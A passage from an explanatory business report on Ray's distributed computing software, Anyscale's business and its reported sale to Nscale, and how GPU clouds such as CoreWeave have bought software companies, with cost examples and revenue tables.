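Ray starts copies of the programs that do most of the mathematics on the right machines, moves data between them and replaces any that fail. Training calculations usually run in PyTorch, the most widely used open-source software for building neural networks. Many companies run finished language models in vLLM, an open-source program that answers many requests at once on the same GPUs.

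Companies were slow to find commercial uses for reinforcement learning, but developers now use it to train reasoning models. A developer has a language model attempt thousands of math or programming problems, scores the attempts and adjusts the model to make good answers more likely. Generating the answers is inference, checking a program may mean running it on a CPU, and adjusting the model is training, so the loop has much the same three parts as the Berkeley students' loop. Nishihara and colleagues write that nearly every open-source framework for doing this with language models runs on Ray. They have an obvious interest in that claim, and it doesn't cover the private tools of the largest AI laboratories.

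### Keeping the GPU busy

Ray Data probably matters most to a company that pays for GPUs by the hour. Suppose a CPU worker needs four seconds to prepare a batch of scans and a GPU needs one second to process it. With one worker, the GPU runs for one second and then waits three for the next batch, so it is busy 25% of the time. With four workers, a batch arrives every second on average and the GPU is busy nearly all the time.

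If the GPU costs $3 an hour and each CPU worker costs $0.10 an hour, the bill for 3,600 batches looks like this, ignoring the few seconds it takes to get started:

| CPU workers | Time | GPU busy | GPU cost | CPU cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 hours | 25% | $12.00 | $0.40 | $12.40 |
| 4 | 1 hour | nearly 100% | $3.00 | $0.40 | $3.40 |
| 8 | 1 hour | nearly 100% | $3.00 | $0.80 | $3.80 |

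Four workers cost the same as one because they finish in a quarter of the time. The entire $9 saving comes from not paying for an idle GPU. Beyond four workers, the GPU is the bottleneck, so extra workers add cost without speeding up the job.

Software like this doesn't automatically raise a GPU cloud's income. In the same example, the cloud's rent from the job falls from $12 to $3. Customers may run more jobs once each one is cheaper, and a customer who has already reserved the GPU pays the same either way.

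The customer often can't add workers, because each GPU machine comes with a fixed number of CPUs. Anyscale says CPU work such as decoding video can take up to 65% of the time for a pass through a dataset of mixed media. If other machines could do all of that work while the GPUs kept running, the pass would take a little over a third as long. But the 65% figure is a maximum from a company that sells software to address this problem, and ordinary text usually needs much less preparation than video.

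Ray Data also adjusts the number of workers during a job, because a long high-resolution video takes much more work to decode than a short one. *The Streaming Batch Model for Efficient and Fault-Tolerant Heterogeneous Execution* (Luan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes and tests the method it uses. Stoica co-wrote the paper, and several of its authors worked at Anyscale.

The method combines two older ones, batch and stream processing. A batch system such as Spark decodes every video before the GPUs start on any. Meanwhile the GPUs sit idle and the decoded videos pile up, which is a serious problem when a 10-megabyte file can expand to 20 gigabytes. A stream system such as Apache Flink runs all the stages at once, but it normally assigns each worker a fixed share of the work at the start. After a crash, many stream systems restart the whole job from its last saved point.

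Ray Data splits the data into partitions, by default no larger than 128 megabytes. As soon as a partition is ready, any suitable free machine can start the next stage on it. When several stages could use a free machine, the scheduler gives it to the stage with the least finished output waiting, because that stage is probably the slowest. The scheduler also estimates how quickly data is leaving the pipeline and lets in new data at about that rate, so that memory doesn't fill up. If a machine fails, Ray recomputes only the partitions that were on it.

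In one experiment, Luan and colleagues used a model to classify part of a collection of 635,000 videos. A machine with one GPU and four virtual CPUs processed 6.2 videos a second. Adding a machine with eight virtual CPUs and no GPU raised the speed to 21.7 videos a second, 94% of the GPU's maximum. So the GPU had been busy about 27% of the time before the change, almost as little as in the invented example. The added machine cut the cost of the job by 60%. The saving in the invented example is larger, about 73%, because its CPUs are much cheaper relative to the GPU.

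They also disconnected the CPU machine ten minutes into the job and brought it back a minute later. Ray Data slowed to the speed of the remaining machine for that minute and then recovered. For comparison, they built a version that saved its progress every five minutes and restarted after a failure, and it made no new progress until the eighteenth minute. Saving more often could probably narrow that gap.

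Their largest test had more mixed results. They trained Stable Diffusion, an image generator, for one pass over more than a billion images. Before the main model can learn from an image, a smaller model has to convert it into numbers, which also works best on a GPU. They tried three ways of doing this conversion, all with the same four large machines of eight GPUs each.

| Method | Where the smaller model ran | Hours | Cost |
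|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's standard data loader | On the training GPUs, during training | 111.3 | $18,192 |
| Ray Data in stages | On the training GPUs, before training | 90.3 | $14,753 |
| Ray Data, streaming | On 40 cheaper GPU machines, during training | 76.8 | $16,275 |

Streaming was the fastest, taking 31% less time than PyTorch's loader. But preparing all the data first was the cheapest by about $1,500, and a team that trains several times on the same images could reuse the converted data. Customers would choose streaming if they were in a hurry, or if they altered the images at random on each pass and so had nothing to reuse.

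In *RayOrch*, Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026), none of whom lists Anyscale as an employer, compared Ray Data with their own system and with Daft, a competing product. The task was to turn PDF files into structured text, with a model reading one page at a time. Ray Data can spread the pages of many documents over the GPUs, but the programmer has to keep track of which page belongs to which document, and in their test program finished pages had to wait until the end to be regrouped into documents. Their own system tracks the pages itself and releases each document as soon as it is complete. It took 13.1% less time than Ray Data and 29.0% less than Daft, so Ray Data took about 18% less time than Daft.

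Ma and colleagues had their own system to promote and may not have tuned the other two as well. But although they found shortcomings in Ray Data, they built their system on the layer beneath it, Ray's tasks and actors, which is a fairly good sign for that layer.

Nvidia's NeMo Curator, software for preparing training data, can run on Ray Data or on another engine called Cosmos Xenna. Nvidia says that running CPU and GPU stages at the same time and rebalancing them automatically keeps GPU workers busy more than 99% of the time after a warm-up.

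Ray Data has also had trouble with memory. Anyscale says two of the biggest reliability problems users reported were jobs running out of memory and jobs moving data to disk unnecessarily. Either could crash a job. Anyscale reports fewer of both in its own tests of version 2.56, but engineers who have lost work to such crashes may well want technical support.

### What Ray leaves to other software

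Ray spreads its tasks and actors across machines that Kubernetes or Slurm finds for it. Kubernetes and Slurm also let many teams share a cluster, while Ray mostly manages the work inside one team's share.

Chris Aniszczyk is the technology chief of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts Kubernetes. He calls Ray and Kubernetes "naturally complementary" in the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray to Deliver a Unified Open Source AI Compute* (2025). Nscale apparently agrees, as it plans to sell Anyscale's software alongside its own managed Kubernetes and Slurm, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nscale buys AI infrastructure optimization startup Anyscale for reported $1.65B* (2026).

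Some of the largest training runs don't use Ray. In these runs, thousands of identical GPUs do the same calculation in step for weeks, which leaves little mixed work for Ray to balance. Engineers can start such a run with Slurm and PyTorch's own tools. In the original tests, Moritz and colleagues trained an image-recognition model on Ray about as fast as on Horovod, a specialized training tool, and within 10% of the speed of TensorFlow, Google's rival to PyTorch. That was impressive for general-purpose software, but people who already had a working training system had no reason to switch.

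Ray doesn't replace Spark for ordinary business data either. According to Ray's older documentation, Ray Data has no interface for SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and isn't recommended as a substitute for Spark in general data work. Leading AI laboratories also still commonly use Spark to prepare training data.

Ray's recovery from failures is also limited. It can replace the machines that do the work, but if the central process directing a Ray Data job dies, the whole job restarts from the beginning. Luan and colleagues acknowledge this and say the same is true of similar systems.

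### Who uses Ray

Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company, was Ray's first major production user, and Uber and Pinterest were among the next. Nishihara and colleagues admit that when they founded Anyscale in 2019, only the earliest adopters needed AI computing on the scale Ray was built for. Wider demand came with large language models.

Ray had reached 237 million downloads by October 2025, according to the Linux Foundation, and Ray's founders said downloads had grown nearly tenfold over the previous year. Downloads are a poor measure of users, because automated systems often download the same software again every time they run. Use of Ray probably grew, but the number of companies using it could have risen by much less than tenfold.

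The list of named users is better evidence. The program for Ray's 2025 conference included the AI companies xAI, Thinking Machines and Perplexity, large technology companies such as Netflix, ByteDance and Apple, and older businesses such as JPMorgan and BMW. A conference talk shows only that some team at the company uses Ray, possibly for a small part of its AI work. Zhitao Li, a director of engineering at Uber, told the Linux Foundation that the company uses Ray for large-scale training, finding the best settings for models and processing data.

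Most of these companies employ strong engineers who can run open-source software themselves. The founders write that Ray drives "billions of dollars of annual compute consumption", but that money goes to whoever supplies the machines. Anyscale earns nothing from Ray itself, so it has to sell something built on it, such as a managed version.

### The transfer to the PyTorch Foundation

On 22 October 2025 Anyscale gave Ray to the PyTorch Foundation, a part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation that also hosts PyTorch and vLLM. The founders said they did this because Ray had a growing community of contributors around the world. They probably had a commercial reason too, since a company that builds its AI systems on Ray for years runs a risk if one start-up controls the project. The start-up could change its terms or be bought by a competitor. Nscale agreed to buy Anyscale nine months after the donation.

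Even before the transfer, Ray's open-source license let anyone copy the code, change it and sell products based on it, and no owner can withdraw that permission for code that is already public. A foundation adds a neutral home for the project's future versions, and usually for its name, so that one company can't easily close off new work or decide who may call their product Ray.

The people who write and approve Ray's code control the project day to day. Under the rules in Ray's *Governance*, anyone can propose a change, but one of the project's committers must approve it before it is added. A technical steering committee sets the project's direction and appoints new committers by a vote of more than two-thirds. A few lead maintainers decide anything the other rules don't cover.

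Companies have no vote under these rules, but they pay many of the people who do. Anyscale's founders created Ray and the company's engineers have done much of the work on it, so whoever employs them can strongly influence which problems they work on. If their employer moved them to other projects, Ray would stay open source, but it might improve more slowly until other companies took up the work.

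Nscale has also promised to join the foundation. Membership alone would not let it approve changes to Ray, because committers need the steering committee's votes. Nscale can buy Anyscale's staff, customers and paid product, but CoreWeave, Amazon or any other rival can keep installing Ray for its own customers without paying Nscale.

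## 2019 to mid-2026: Anyscale builds a business on Ray

Nishihara, Moritz and Stoica founded Anyscale in 2019 to make money from Ray, which they were giving away. Companies built on free software usually offer to run it for customers, and many also keep a better version for those who pay. Anyscale does both, and also sells support and training.

A hospital can use KubeRay, a free tool, to install Ray on a Kubernetes cluster. Its engineers then have to keep software versions the same on every machine, work out why jobs failed, and shut down idle GPUs. Albergotti (2024), in *Anyscale, software provider for OpenAI and other major firms, hires new CEO*, writes that Anyscale found a market in small and medium-sized businesses that want to train models but don't have the technical staff to handle the infrastructure.

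### What customers pay for

An engineer on the Anyscale platform starts in a "workspace", an ordinary coding environment connected to a Ray cluster that takes less than a minute to start. Finished code runs either as a job, which ends when the work is done, or as a service, which keeps running to answer requests. The platform adds machines when the workload grows and removes them when it shrinks, and it can test a new model on some of the traffic before replacing the old one. Anyscale also advertises protection for the head node, the machine that coordinates a Ray cluster. If the head node fails, everything running on the cluster can stop.

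Dashboards show where a job is slow, and the platform keeps logs so engineers can investigate failures later. It also records which datasets went into each model, information a hospital might need for an audit. Managers can set budgets.

The hospital may care more about where its data goes. Anyscale therefore sells the platform in two forms.

| | Hosted by Anyscale | In the customer's own cloud |
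|---|---|---|
| Machines | Anyscale supplies them, in a few regions | The customer's account with any cloud, or its own building |
| Data | On infrastructure that Anyscale manages | Inside the customer's private network |
| Support | Business hours, five requests | Day and night, unlimited requests |
| Billing | Monthly, by credit card | Invoice from Anyscale or the cloud provider |

In the second form, the scans can stay in the hospital's account. Anyscale says that on Microsoft's Azure cloud, the platform also follows the customer's existing login and permission rules, so the hospital's current administrators decide who can open what.

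Anyscale charges by the hour for the machines its software manages, with no fixed monthly fee. In June 2026 the list price was 9.29 "Anyscale Credits" an hour for a machine with an H100, a powerful Nvidia GPU, and 0.57 for one with the much older and weaker T4. An earlier Anyscale price list set one credit equal to one dollar. Large customers get discounts if they commit to spend a certain amount. On the online marketplace run by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, they commit a dollar amount to spend on the platform, support, advice and training. AWS lists these purchases as non-refundable.

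Customers who use their own cloud account also pay the cloud provider for the machines. Spheron, a competitor, puts the total for an H100 at 1.5 to 2 times the price of renting the bare machine. Spheron is likely to have picked a comparison that makes Anyscale look expensive, and some of the gap comes from the hyperscalers' high prices.

### The paid version of Ray

Anyscale also has a faster, proprietary version of Ray, available only on its platform. It released this version in 2024 as RayTurbo and now calls it the Anyscale Runtime. The Runtime uses the same commands as free Ray, so, as Anyscale points out, customers can switch to it or back to free Ray without rewriting their code.

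The company has published many performance claims, with several different comparisons.

| Anyscale's claim | Compared with |
|---|---|
| Runs a vision model over about 10 terabytes of images in 431 seconds instead of 772 | Free Ray |
| Starts reading a one-terabyte dataset up to 4.5 times faster | Free Ray |
| Adds copies of a large language model, Llama-3-70B, 5.1 times faster | Free Ray |
| Runs language models in bulk for up to six times less money | Amazon's Bedrock service and OpenAI |
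| Cuts total cost by up to 90% | A patchwork of separate tools |

The image test is the most useful of these because Anyscale used a cluster of fixed size and published the code so others could repeat it. The paid version took 44% less time. On the same machines, a customer would therefore save money if Anyscale's fee added less than about 79% to the hourly cost. With a 50% fee, a job that cost $100 on free Ray would cost about $84. If the GPUs are already busy nearly all the time, the possible speedup is much smaller, and the fee could easily exceed the savings.

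Anyscale's product page, *RayTurbo*, advertises "up to 4.5x" faster running of read-heavy data jobs. In its technical post, Anyscale measured a 4.5-times speedup only for startup, when Ray finds out which files it has to read. The two figures probably come from the same work, but the product page applies the result to the whole job. If a two-hour job spends two minutes starting up, a start 4.5 times faster saves about a minute and a half.

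The comparison with Bedrock and OpenAI is also weak evidence about the paid version of Ray. Those services charge by the token, and a customer with enough work to fill a GPU can often save by renting one instead. The free version of Ray might have achieved much of the same saving. The Next Web's *Nscale buys Anyscale for about $1.65bn to move up the AI stack* (2026) repeats the 90% claim, attributing it to the company. The term "patchwork" could mean almost anything.

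The free version of Ray also keeps improving. Google Cloud describes changes to Ray Serve that reduce delays by letting a model's answer return to the user without passing through Ray's router. Google worked with Anyscale to measure the results. Improvements like these attract more people to Ray, but they reduce the advantage of Anyscale's paid product over the free one.

### Investors, customers and a new chief executive

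Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, led a $20.6 million investment in Anyscale in 2019. Nishihara told Albergotti that skeptics thought only a handful of companies like Google could use Ray, and that people most often asked him whether a single machine wasn't enough.

Anyscale raised $100 million in 2021 at a valuation of $1 billion, its last known valuation before the sale, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale Agrees to Buy Anyscale in Push Into AI Software*. Existing investors added $99 million in 2022, according to Intel Capital, which was one of them. Anyscale's total funding came to about $259 million.

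In 2023 Anyscale also tried selling the output of language models. It launched Anyscale Endpoints, which let developers add open-source language models to their applications, Nvidia reported at the time. By June 2026, everything on Anyscale's price list was charged by the machine-hour.

Nishihara ran the company until July 2024, when Keerti Melkote replaced him. Melkote had founded Aruba Networks, a maker of wireless networking equipment, and sold it for $3 billion. Nishihara had proposed the change to the board because he preferred working on the product to making sales pitches, and he stayed to work on the product. According to the newsletter Runtime, he also thought that mainstream businesses were ready to put generative AI into everyday use and would probably need help, which made it a good time to hire someone who knew how to sell to them.

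When he announced Melkote's appointment, Nishihara wrote that revenue was "on track to quadruple" that year. In the same post, Anyscale said that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with Ray and that Amazon used it on exabytes of data (an exabyte is a million terabytes). Nishihara also reported that about 120,000 clusters a week ran Ray in 2024, but most of them presumably brought Anyscale no revenue.

The customers Anyscale named in 2026 were smaller. They included Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange; Runway, which makes video-generating models; and Bedrock Robotics, which automates construction machinery. Runway and Bedrock handle a lot of video or sensor data, so they have the mix of CPU and GPU work that suits Ray.

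On the day of the sale agreement, the founders wrote in a post published by Anyscale that revenue had grown by over 70% from the previous quarter. Singh, reporting for Reuters, described this growth as "sequential", but several other reports left out the comparison, and readers may have taken the figure for growth over a year.

If revenue kept growing 70 percent each quarter, it would increase more than eightfold in a year. But one quarter's growth can depend on one or two large contracts, and the founders gave no dollar figures. Revenue could have grown from $5 million to $8.5 million, or from $50 million to $85 million. BTW Media, a technology news site, notes that the announcement also left out profit margins and how many customers stay.

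### Selling through the hyperscalers

Anyscale has almost no GPUs of its own, so it has sold mainly through the large clouds, which benefit because Anyscale's customers rent their machines. Google Cloud announced that it would connect RayTurbo to its managed Kubernetes service, and Amazon lists Anyscale's platform on its marketplace.

Anyscale's closest cloud partnership was with Microsoft. In September 2025 Anyscale joined Azure's marketplace, and two months later Anyscale (2025) announced a service developed with Microsoft, which was first offered to selected customers and later opened in public preview. Microsoft's *Anyscale on Azure pricing* explains that Azure customers get a single bill for the machines and Anyscale's software. The spending also counts towards the minimum that many large companies have committed to spend on Azure. A hospital that still had committed Azure money to spend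 could therefore try Anyscale without a new budget.

Microsoft's staff recommended Anyscale's paid product over the free option, KubeRay run by the customer. Qian, Mital and Kilty (2026) write in *Scaling Anyscale Ray Workloads on AKS* that Anyscale's version grows to larger clusters and is easier to monitor and operate. InfoQ's *Running Ray at Scale on AKS* (2026) lists the three problems their guidance addresses, including that customers can't always get enough GPUs.

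The Azure service was still in preview in November 2026. Microsoft warns that it is available only in some regions and has no service-level agreement, a promise about how reliably it will run. Cautious companies usually wait for such a promise before they put important work on a service, so the Azure service had probably earned little by the time Anyscale agreed to the sale.

### Competitors

The same clouds also compete with Anyscale. Albergotti notes that Amazon already sold services based on Ray in 2024, and Google's AI platform, Vertex AI, can run Ray clusters. Microsoft chose to sell Anyscale's product, but Ray's license allows it to build its own.

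Databricks is an awkward competitor for Anyscale because Stoica co-founded both companies and was Databricks' executive chairman in 2024. Databricks grew out of Spark, which the Berkeley students had tried before they wrote Ray. Its customers can run Ray on Databricks clusters, and a company that already keeps its data there has little reason to add a second supplier.

Newer companies offer simpler services than Anyscale's. GigaGPU, which rents out GPU servers, names Modal, RunPod and Together AI as alternatives to Anyscale. Modal runs a developer's Python code on GPUs and charges only while the code is running. Together AI offers ready-made models through an interface. A hospital that only wants to send questions to a standard model doesn't need Ray or Anyscale.

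Anyscale's most common competitor is probably a company's own engineering team running the free version of Ray. Suppose Anyscale's fee adds 50% to the cost of the machines. A company that spends $400,000 a year on machines would pay Anyscale $200,000, which might not cover one good infrastructure engineer in San Francisco. A company that spends $20 million would pay $10 million, enough to hire a whole team. Discounts and Anyscale's faster runtime narrow the difference, but it becomes more tempting to stop paying as a customer grows.

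### Reasons to sell and reasons not to

The founders gave a technical reason for selling. They wrote that AI software now has to take account of the hardware beneath it, such as which GPUs share a rack and which machines are failing, and that "Optimizing one layer at a time is no longer enough". The argument has some merit, because a scheduler that knows which GPUs share the fastest links can put closely connected tasks on them.

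This doesn't show that Anyscale had to sell. BTW Media points out that cloud providers already publish information about how their machines are connected, and that Nscale and Anyscale gave no measurements of a jointly designed system. The founders' post also credits engineers from Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies with improving how Ray handles the layout of a cluster over the past year, while Anyscale was still independent.

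They also said customers would get access to Nscale's GPUs. This is a more convincing reason, because Anyscale's software is of little use without GPUs to run it on. As Spheron notes, if Amazon has no H200s in a region, Anyscale's customers on Amazon can't get them there either. A supply contract might have solved this without a sale, but Nscale would then have had less reason to put Anyscale ahead of customers like Microsoft.

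The financial reasons for the sale can only be inferred. The reported price of $1.65 billion was 65% above the 2021 valuation, a rise of about 11% a year over the almost five years that investors from that round had waited. Investors from 2019 almost certainly did far better. The owners would have been foolish to accept that price if they had expected revenue to keep growing by 70% a quarter, so they probably expected growth to slow or worried about what the hyperscalers would do next.

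Anyscale's best reason to stay independent was neutrality. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could all sell its software without helping a rival cloud, and customers could trust it to treat every cloud alike. Anyscale says its platform will still run on all the major clouds after the sale. Patience (2026), in *Nscale Acquires Anyscale*, suggests watching whether other providers back away from Anyscale once Nscale owns it. Microsoft would be in the oddest position, since it sells Anyscale's software, competes with Nscale for business customers, and is Nscale's largest customer.

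## 2025 to mid-2026: CoreWeave and other GPU clouds buy software companies

On 4 March 2025, CoreWeave agreed to buy Weights & Biases, whose software helps developers track AI experiments. Like Nscale after it, CoreWeave was a GPU cloud buying a software company while preparing to list in New York. It had made its prospectus public the day before the agreement, according to Davis Polk's *CoreWeave acquisition of Weights and Biases* (2025). Microsoft supplied 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, up from 35% in 2023, according to CRN's *Seven Things To Know About CoreWeave’s S-1*, which cites the prospectus.

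CoreWeave's purchase is the closest precedent for the Anyscale deal, and by November 2026 the company had published six sets of quarterly figures since completing it. CoreWeave now depends much less on one customer, but the software it bought seems to have contributed only a little to that change.

### The purchase of Weights & Biases

Suppose the hospital's engineers are training a model to find tumors in scans. They don't know how fast the model should learn or which version of the data works best, so they try 200 combinations. Each run takes hours and produces thousands of measurements. If the engineers keep their notes in spreadsheets and file names, a month later they may not remember which settings produced the best model.

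With Weights & Biases, they add a few lines to the training program, which then sends its settings and results to a shared dashboard. They can rank the 200 runs by accuracy, compare them on one chart and stop a bad run early. The company also sells tools for testing finished AI applications and monitoring them in use.

The software records a job but doesn't run it, so the hospital would see the same dashboard whether it trained on Amazon's machines, CoreWeave's or its own. CoreWeave promised that customers could keep choosing any infrastructure provider, according to Pulse 2.0's *CoreWeave*. The promise reassured existing users, but it also meant that CoreWeave would have to persuade them separately to rent its GPUs.

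CoreWeave (2025) said the purchase would create an "end-to-end platform" where AI laboratories and ordinary companies could build, adjust and run their models with one supplier. The deal closed on 5 May 2025, about five weeks after CoreWeave listed on the Nasdaq. insideHPC's *CoreWeave Completes Acquisition of Weights & Biases* (2025) quotes Intrator as saying that the purchase built on the listing and created "new vectors for growth". The timing was convenient because investors had just learned how much CoreWeave relied on Microsoft, and the company could now tell them about a product for thousands of other developers.

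Early reports overstated the price CoreWeave paid for Weights & Biases. The Information reported $1.7 billion, and SiliconANGLE's *IPO-bound CoreWeave to buy AI developer Weights & Biases* (2025) gave $1.4 billion in its headline. CoreWeave (2026) puts the price at $1.03 billion in its report for the first quarter of 2026, or about $1.1 billion with the staff share awards that it counts separately. It paid nearly all of this in its own shares, which had no market price when the two companies signed, so any early figure was partly a guess about what the shares would be worth once listed. The $1.65 billion reported for Anyscale also comes from an unnamed source and could prove just as inaccurate.

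Paying in shares saved CoreWeave a lot of cash. CoreWeave had said in its prospectus that it might use money from the listing for the purchase, according to Quartr's *CoreWeave (CRWV) Registration Filing summary*. The cash part of the price was $96 million, and the acquired company had $51 million in the bank.

CoreWeave's accounts also divide the price among the things it bought.

| What CoreWeave acquired | Value in its accounts |
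|---|---|
| Technology | $162 million |
| Relationships with existing customers | $36 million |
| Trade name | $10 million |
| Goodwill | $793 million |
| Cash and other items, minus debts | $28 million |

Goodwill, the part of a price that accountants can't assign to anything specific, made up more than three-quarters of what CoreWeave paid. CoreWeave attributes it mainly to the staff and to the benefits it expected from combining the two companies' technology. Existing customer relationships made up less than 4% of the price. They may be worth more if the customers start renting GPUs, but in May 2025 CoreWeave could only hope they would.

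In September 2025 CoreWeave also acquired OpenPipe, which helps developers train AI agents by reinforcement learning. In October it added Marimo, the maker of an open-source coding notebook, and in November Monolith, whose models help engineers run fewer physical tests. OpenPipe and Weights & Biases launched their first joint product in October, a reinforcement learning service that doesn't require customers to manage any machines. The launch came five months after CoreWeave completed its purchase of Weights & Biases.

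### How CoreWeave came to depend less on Microsoft

CoreWeave identifies its largest customers only by letter in its quarterly reports. The figures below for the two latest quarters come from Sean's *Customer Concentration, Explained* (2026), and the second customer's share in 2024 comes from Futuriom's *CoreWeave IPO Filing Offers a Glimpse Inside* (2025).

| Period | Revenue | Largest customer | Second-largest customer |
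|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.9 billion | 62% | 15% |
| 2025 | $5.1 billion | 67% | under 10% |
| January to March 2026 | $2.1 billion | 45% | 20% |
| April to June 2026 | $2.6 billion | 36% | 26% |
| July to September 2026 | $3.7 billion | 30% | 24% |

Microsoft was CoreWeave's largest customer in 2024 and 2025. It may not have been the largest in the latest quarter, because CoreWeave warns that the letter it uses to label a customer can stand for a different company from one report to the next. Sean therefore advises against reading the falling percentages as one buyer leaving.

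The dollar amounts support this. In the third quarter of 2025, one customer, presumably Microsoft, accounted for 67% of CoreWeave's $1.37 billion in revenue, or about $915 million. A year later, the two largest customers paid about $1.1 billion and $880 million. If Microsoft is either of them, its spending was either about 4% lower or about 20% higher, while CoreWeave's total revenue rose by 168%. Microsoft's share fell because other customers bought much more.

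In September 2025, two of those customers, OpenAI and Meta, committed to pay CoreWeave up to $6.5 billion and up to $14.2 billion respectively, over periods ending in 2031. These orders could account for about four-fifths of the more than $25 billion that CoreWeave added to its backlog that quarter, according to CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Meta was buying more under an existing agreement. Both companies spend billions on their own AI laboratories and were buying computing capacity, much as Microsoft had, so it is hard to believe that a dashboard for experiments was the deciding factor in their orders.

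CoreWeave's sales to smaller customers also grew quickly. Customers outside the top two paid it about $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A year earlier, all customers except the largest had paid a total of $450 million. Some of these smaller customers could still be large, since one that accounted for just under 10% of revenue would be spending almost $1.5 billion a year. Some of the growth probably came from AI laboratories.

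CoreWeave has also attracted customers in construction machinery, drug development and trading. In CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Intrator named Caterpillar, which will train models for self-driving construction machines, and Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to develop drugs. He also named two trading firms, Flow Traders and IMC. Another trading firm, Jane Street, invested $1 billion in CoreWeave after expanding its contract with the company, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Reports $2.58 Billion Q2 2026 Revenue Amid Infrastructure Expansion*.

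Intrator said the trading firms chose CoreWeave because it could run demanding jobs quickly and reliably. If so, software helped win them, but mainly the software CoreWeave had written itself to manage its clusters. The purchase of Weights & Biases would have made little difference to firms that chose a provider for speed and reliability.

Lenders still value the big contracts most. *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that in November 2026 CoreWeave was preparing a loan secured on particular customer contracts, and that early talks pointed to a yield of 7% to 7.5%. That was about half the yield on its ordinary bonds, which depend on the credit of the whole company. A broader mix of customers may make CoreWeave safer over time, but the lower borrowing cost came from specific customers' commitments.

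### What the software brought in

CoreWeave doesn't report revenue from Weights & Biases separately. It says Weights & Biases' results since the purchase are "not material" to its own, meaning too small to matter to investors. CoreWeave's revenue was $5.1 billion in 2025, so a business with revenue of $50 million could easily fit that description.

The best later figure for CoreWeave's software revenue also includes storage, CPUs and networking. Nitin Agrawal, the company's finance chief, said in August 2026 that the four together were bringing in revenue at a rate of over $400 million a year. CoreWeave's total revenue was then running at about $10.3 billion a year, so the four made up about 4% of it, and software alone must have made up less.

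Even if none of those sales went to the two largest customers, they would make up only about a tenth of the revenue from all other customers. The rest was mostly GPU rental. The group is still worth having because, as Agrawal said, it earns better margins than the rest of the business. But its revenue of about $100 million a quarter would have covered less than an eighth of CoreWeave's $846 million interest bill for the third quarter.

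CoreWeave's managed inference service has grown much faster. Intrator said its "booked" annual revenue had risen from $1 million to more than $100 million within a few months of launch, and he expected at least $250 million by the end of 2026. Booked revenue includes signed business that may not have started. Customers include Grammarly, which makes a writing assistant and is much closer than Meta to the kind of company Nscale hopes to win.

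Weights & Biases deserves some of the credit for CoreWeave's new customers. The two teams built an inference service together in 2025, and customers can use Weights & Biases' tools to check how well a model performs after they deploy it. But many companies already sell cheap access to open models without owning anything like Weights & Biases, so CoreWeave's fast GPUs and low prices may have been the main reason the customers came.

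Software could also bring in customers who later rent GPUs, as Intrator argued on the August call. He said that more customers use CoreWeave's development tools than its core cloud, and that developers who build AI applications today are "the AI cloud infrastructure customers of tomorrow". A start-up might use Weights & Biases for a year, find that it needs 500 GPUs, and rent them from CoreWeave because it already knows the company.

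This is plausible, but Intrator didn't say in his remarks how many Weights & Biases users had gone on to rent CoreWeave's GPUs. There could be quite a few that the other figures don't show.

| What CoreWeave reported | What it might show | Why it is weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud customers committed to spending at least $1 million rose by about 150% in 2025 | Many more mid-sized customers | They may have come for scarce GPUs |
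| Developers had tracked more than a billion training runs by August 2026 | Weights & Biases is still popular | The runs can take place on any cloud |
| Monolith's engineers work with Nissan and ZF | A software purchase brought contact with large manufacturers | They may rent very few GPUs |
| About 90% of the growth in revenue over the year to the third quarter of 2026 came from existing customers | New customers added only about $230 million | A former Weights & Biases user might count as existing |

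Small customers who rent by the hour haven't become more important either. Committed contracts supplied 98% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, the same as a year earlier, according to Sean. The remaining 2% grew from roughly $27 million to $73 million, but only because total revenue grew.

The GPU shortage makes the test a little unfair. Intrator said that a lack of capacity was the only thing limiting the growth of managed inference. When several customers want every new chip, a GPU cloud can fill its data centers without relying on software to attract them, and it can raise its prices, as CoreWeave did by about 25% in July 2026. The software might be more useful when GPUs are easier to get, because customers could then choose among suppliers and familiar tools could keep them from leaving, but nobody has yet been able to observe this.

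### Purchases by Nebius and the chipmakers

Nebius, a third GPU cloud, bought Eigen AI for $643 million in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nscale owns the power and the data centres*. Eigen's software makes AI models cheaper to run, which can be worth more to a GPU cloud than a tool that records experiments.

How much a cloud gains from more efficient software depends on what it sells. Suppose a GPU costs the cloud $2 an hour and produces ten million tokens an hour, which the cloud sells at 30 cents per million. The cloud earns $3 and keeps $1. If better software doubles the output and the price holds, the cloud earns $6 and keeps $4. If it instead rents out the GPU for $3 an hour, it still earns $3, and the customer gets the extra tokens. Efficient software therefore helps a cloud most when it charges by the token, at least until competitors catch up and the price of tokens falls.

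Sean reports that Nebius's largest customer supplied 33% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which is close to CoreWeave's figure. Eigen is very unlikely to have affected that share after four months. The two GPU clouds have different software but depend on their largest customers to a similar degree, which is at least consistent with the idea that a few big contracts determine that dependence.

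Chipmakers are also buying this kind of software. Qualcomm agreed to buy Modular in the summer of 2026. Modular makes a compiler, a program that translates developers' code into instructions for a particular chip. A compiler helps a company compete with Nvidia in AI chips, because developers will be more willing to switch if their code still works.

Nvidia's purchases are closer to what GPU clouds sell. In December 2024 it completed its purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software lets several teams share a pool of GPUs. If one team's machines are idle overnight, another team can use them until morning. A year later Nvidia bought SchedMD, the main developer of Slurm. CoreWeave and Nscale both sell managed Slurm, so their chip supplier now also leads development of one of their main software products.

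Nvidia has released Run:ai's scheduler as open-source software and promised to keep Slurm open to all. It makes its money on chips, so it gains whenever clusters are easier to use. But free software from Nvidia makes it harder for the GPU clouds it supplies to charge extra for the same kind of software. Anyscale has some protection, since Run:ai and Slurm decide which team gets which machines, while Ray divides the work inside a job. Still, customers who get Run:ai's scheduler and Slurm for free may resist paying much for Anyscale's software.

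### How Nscale's position differs

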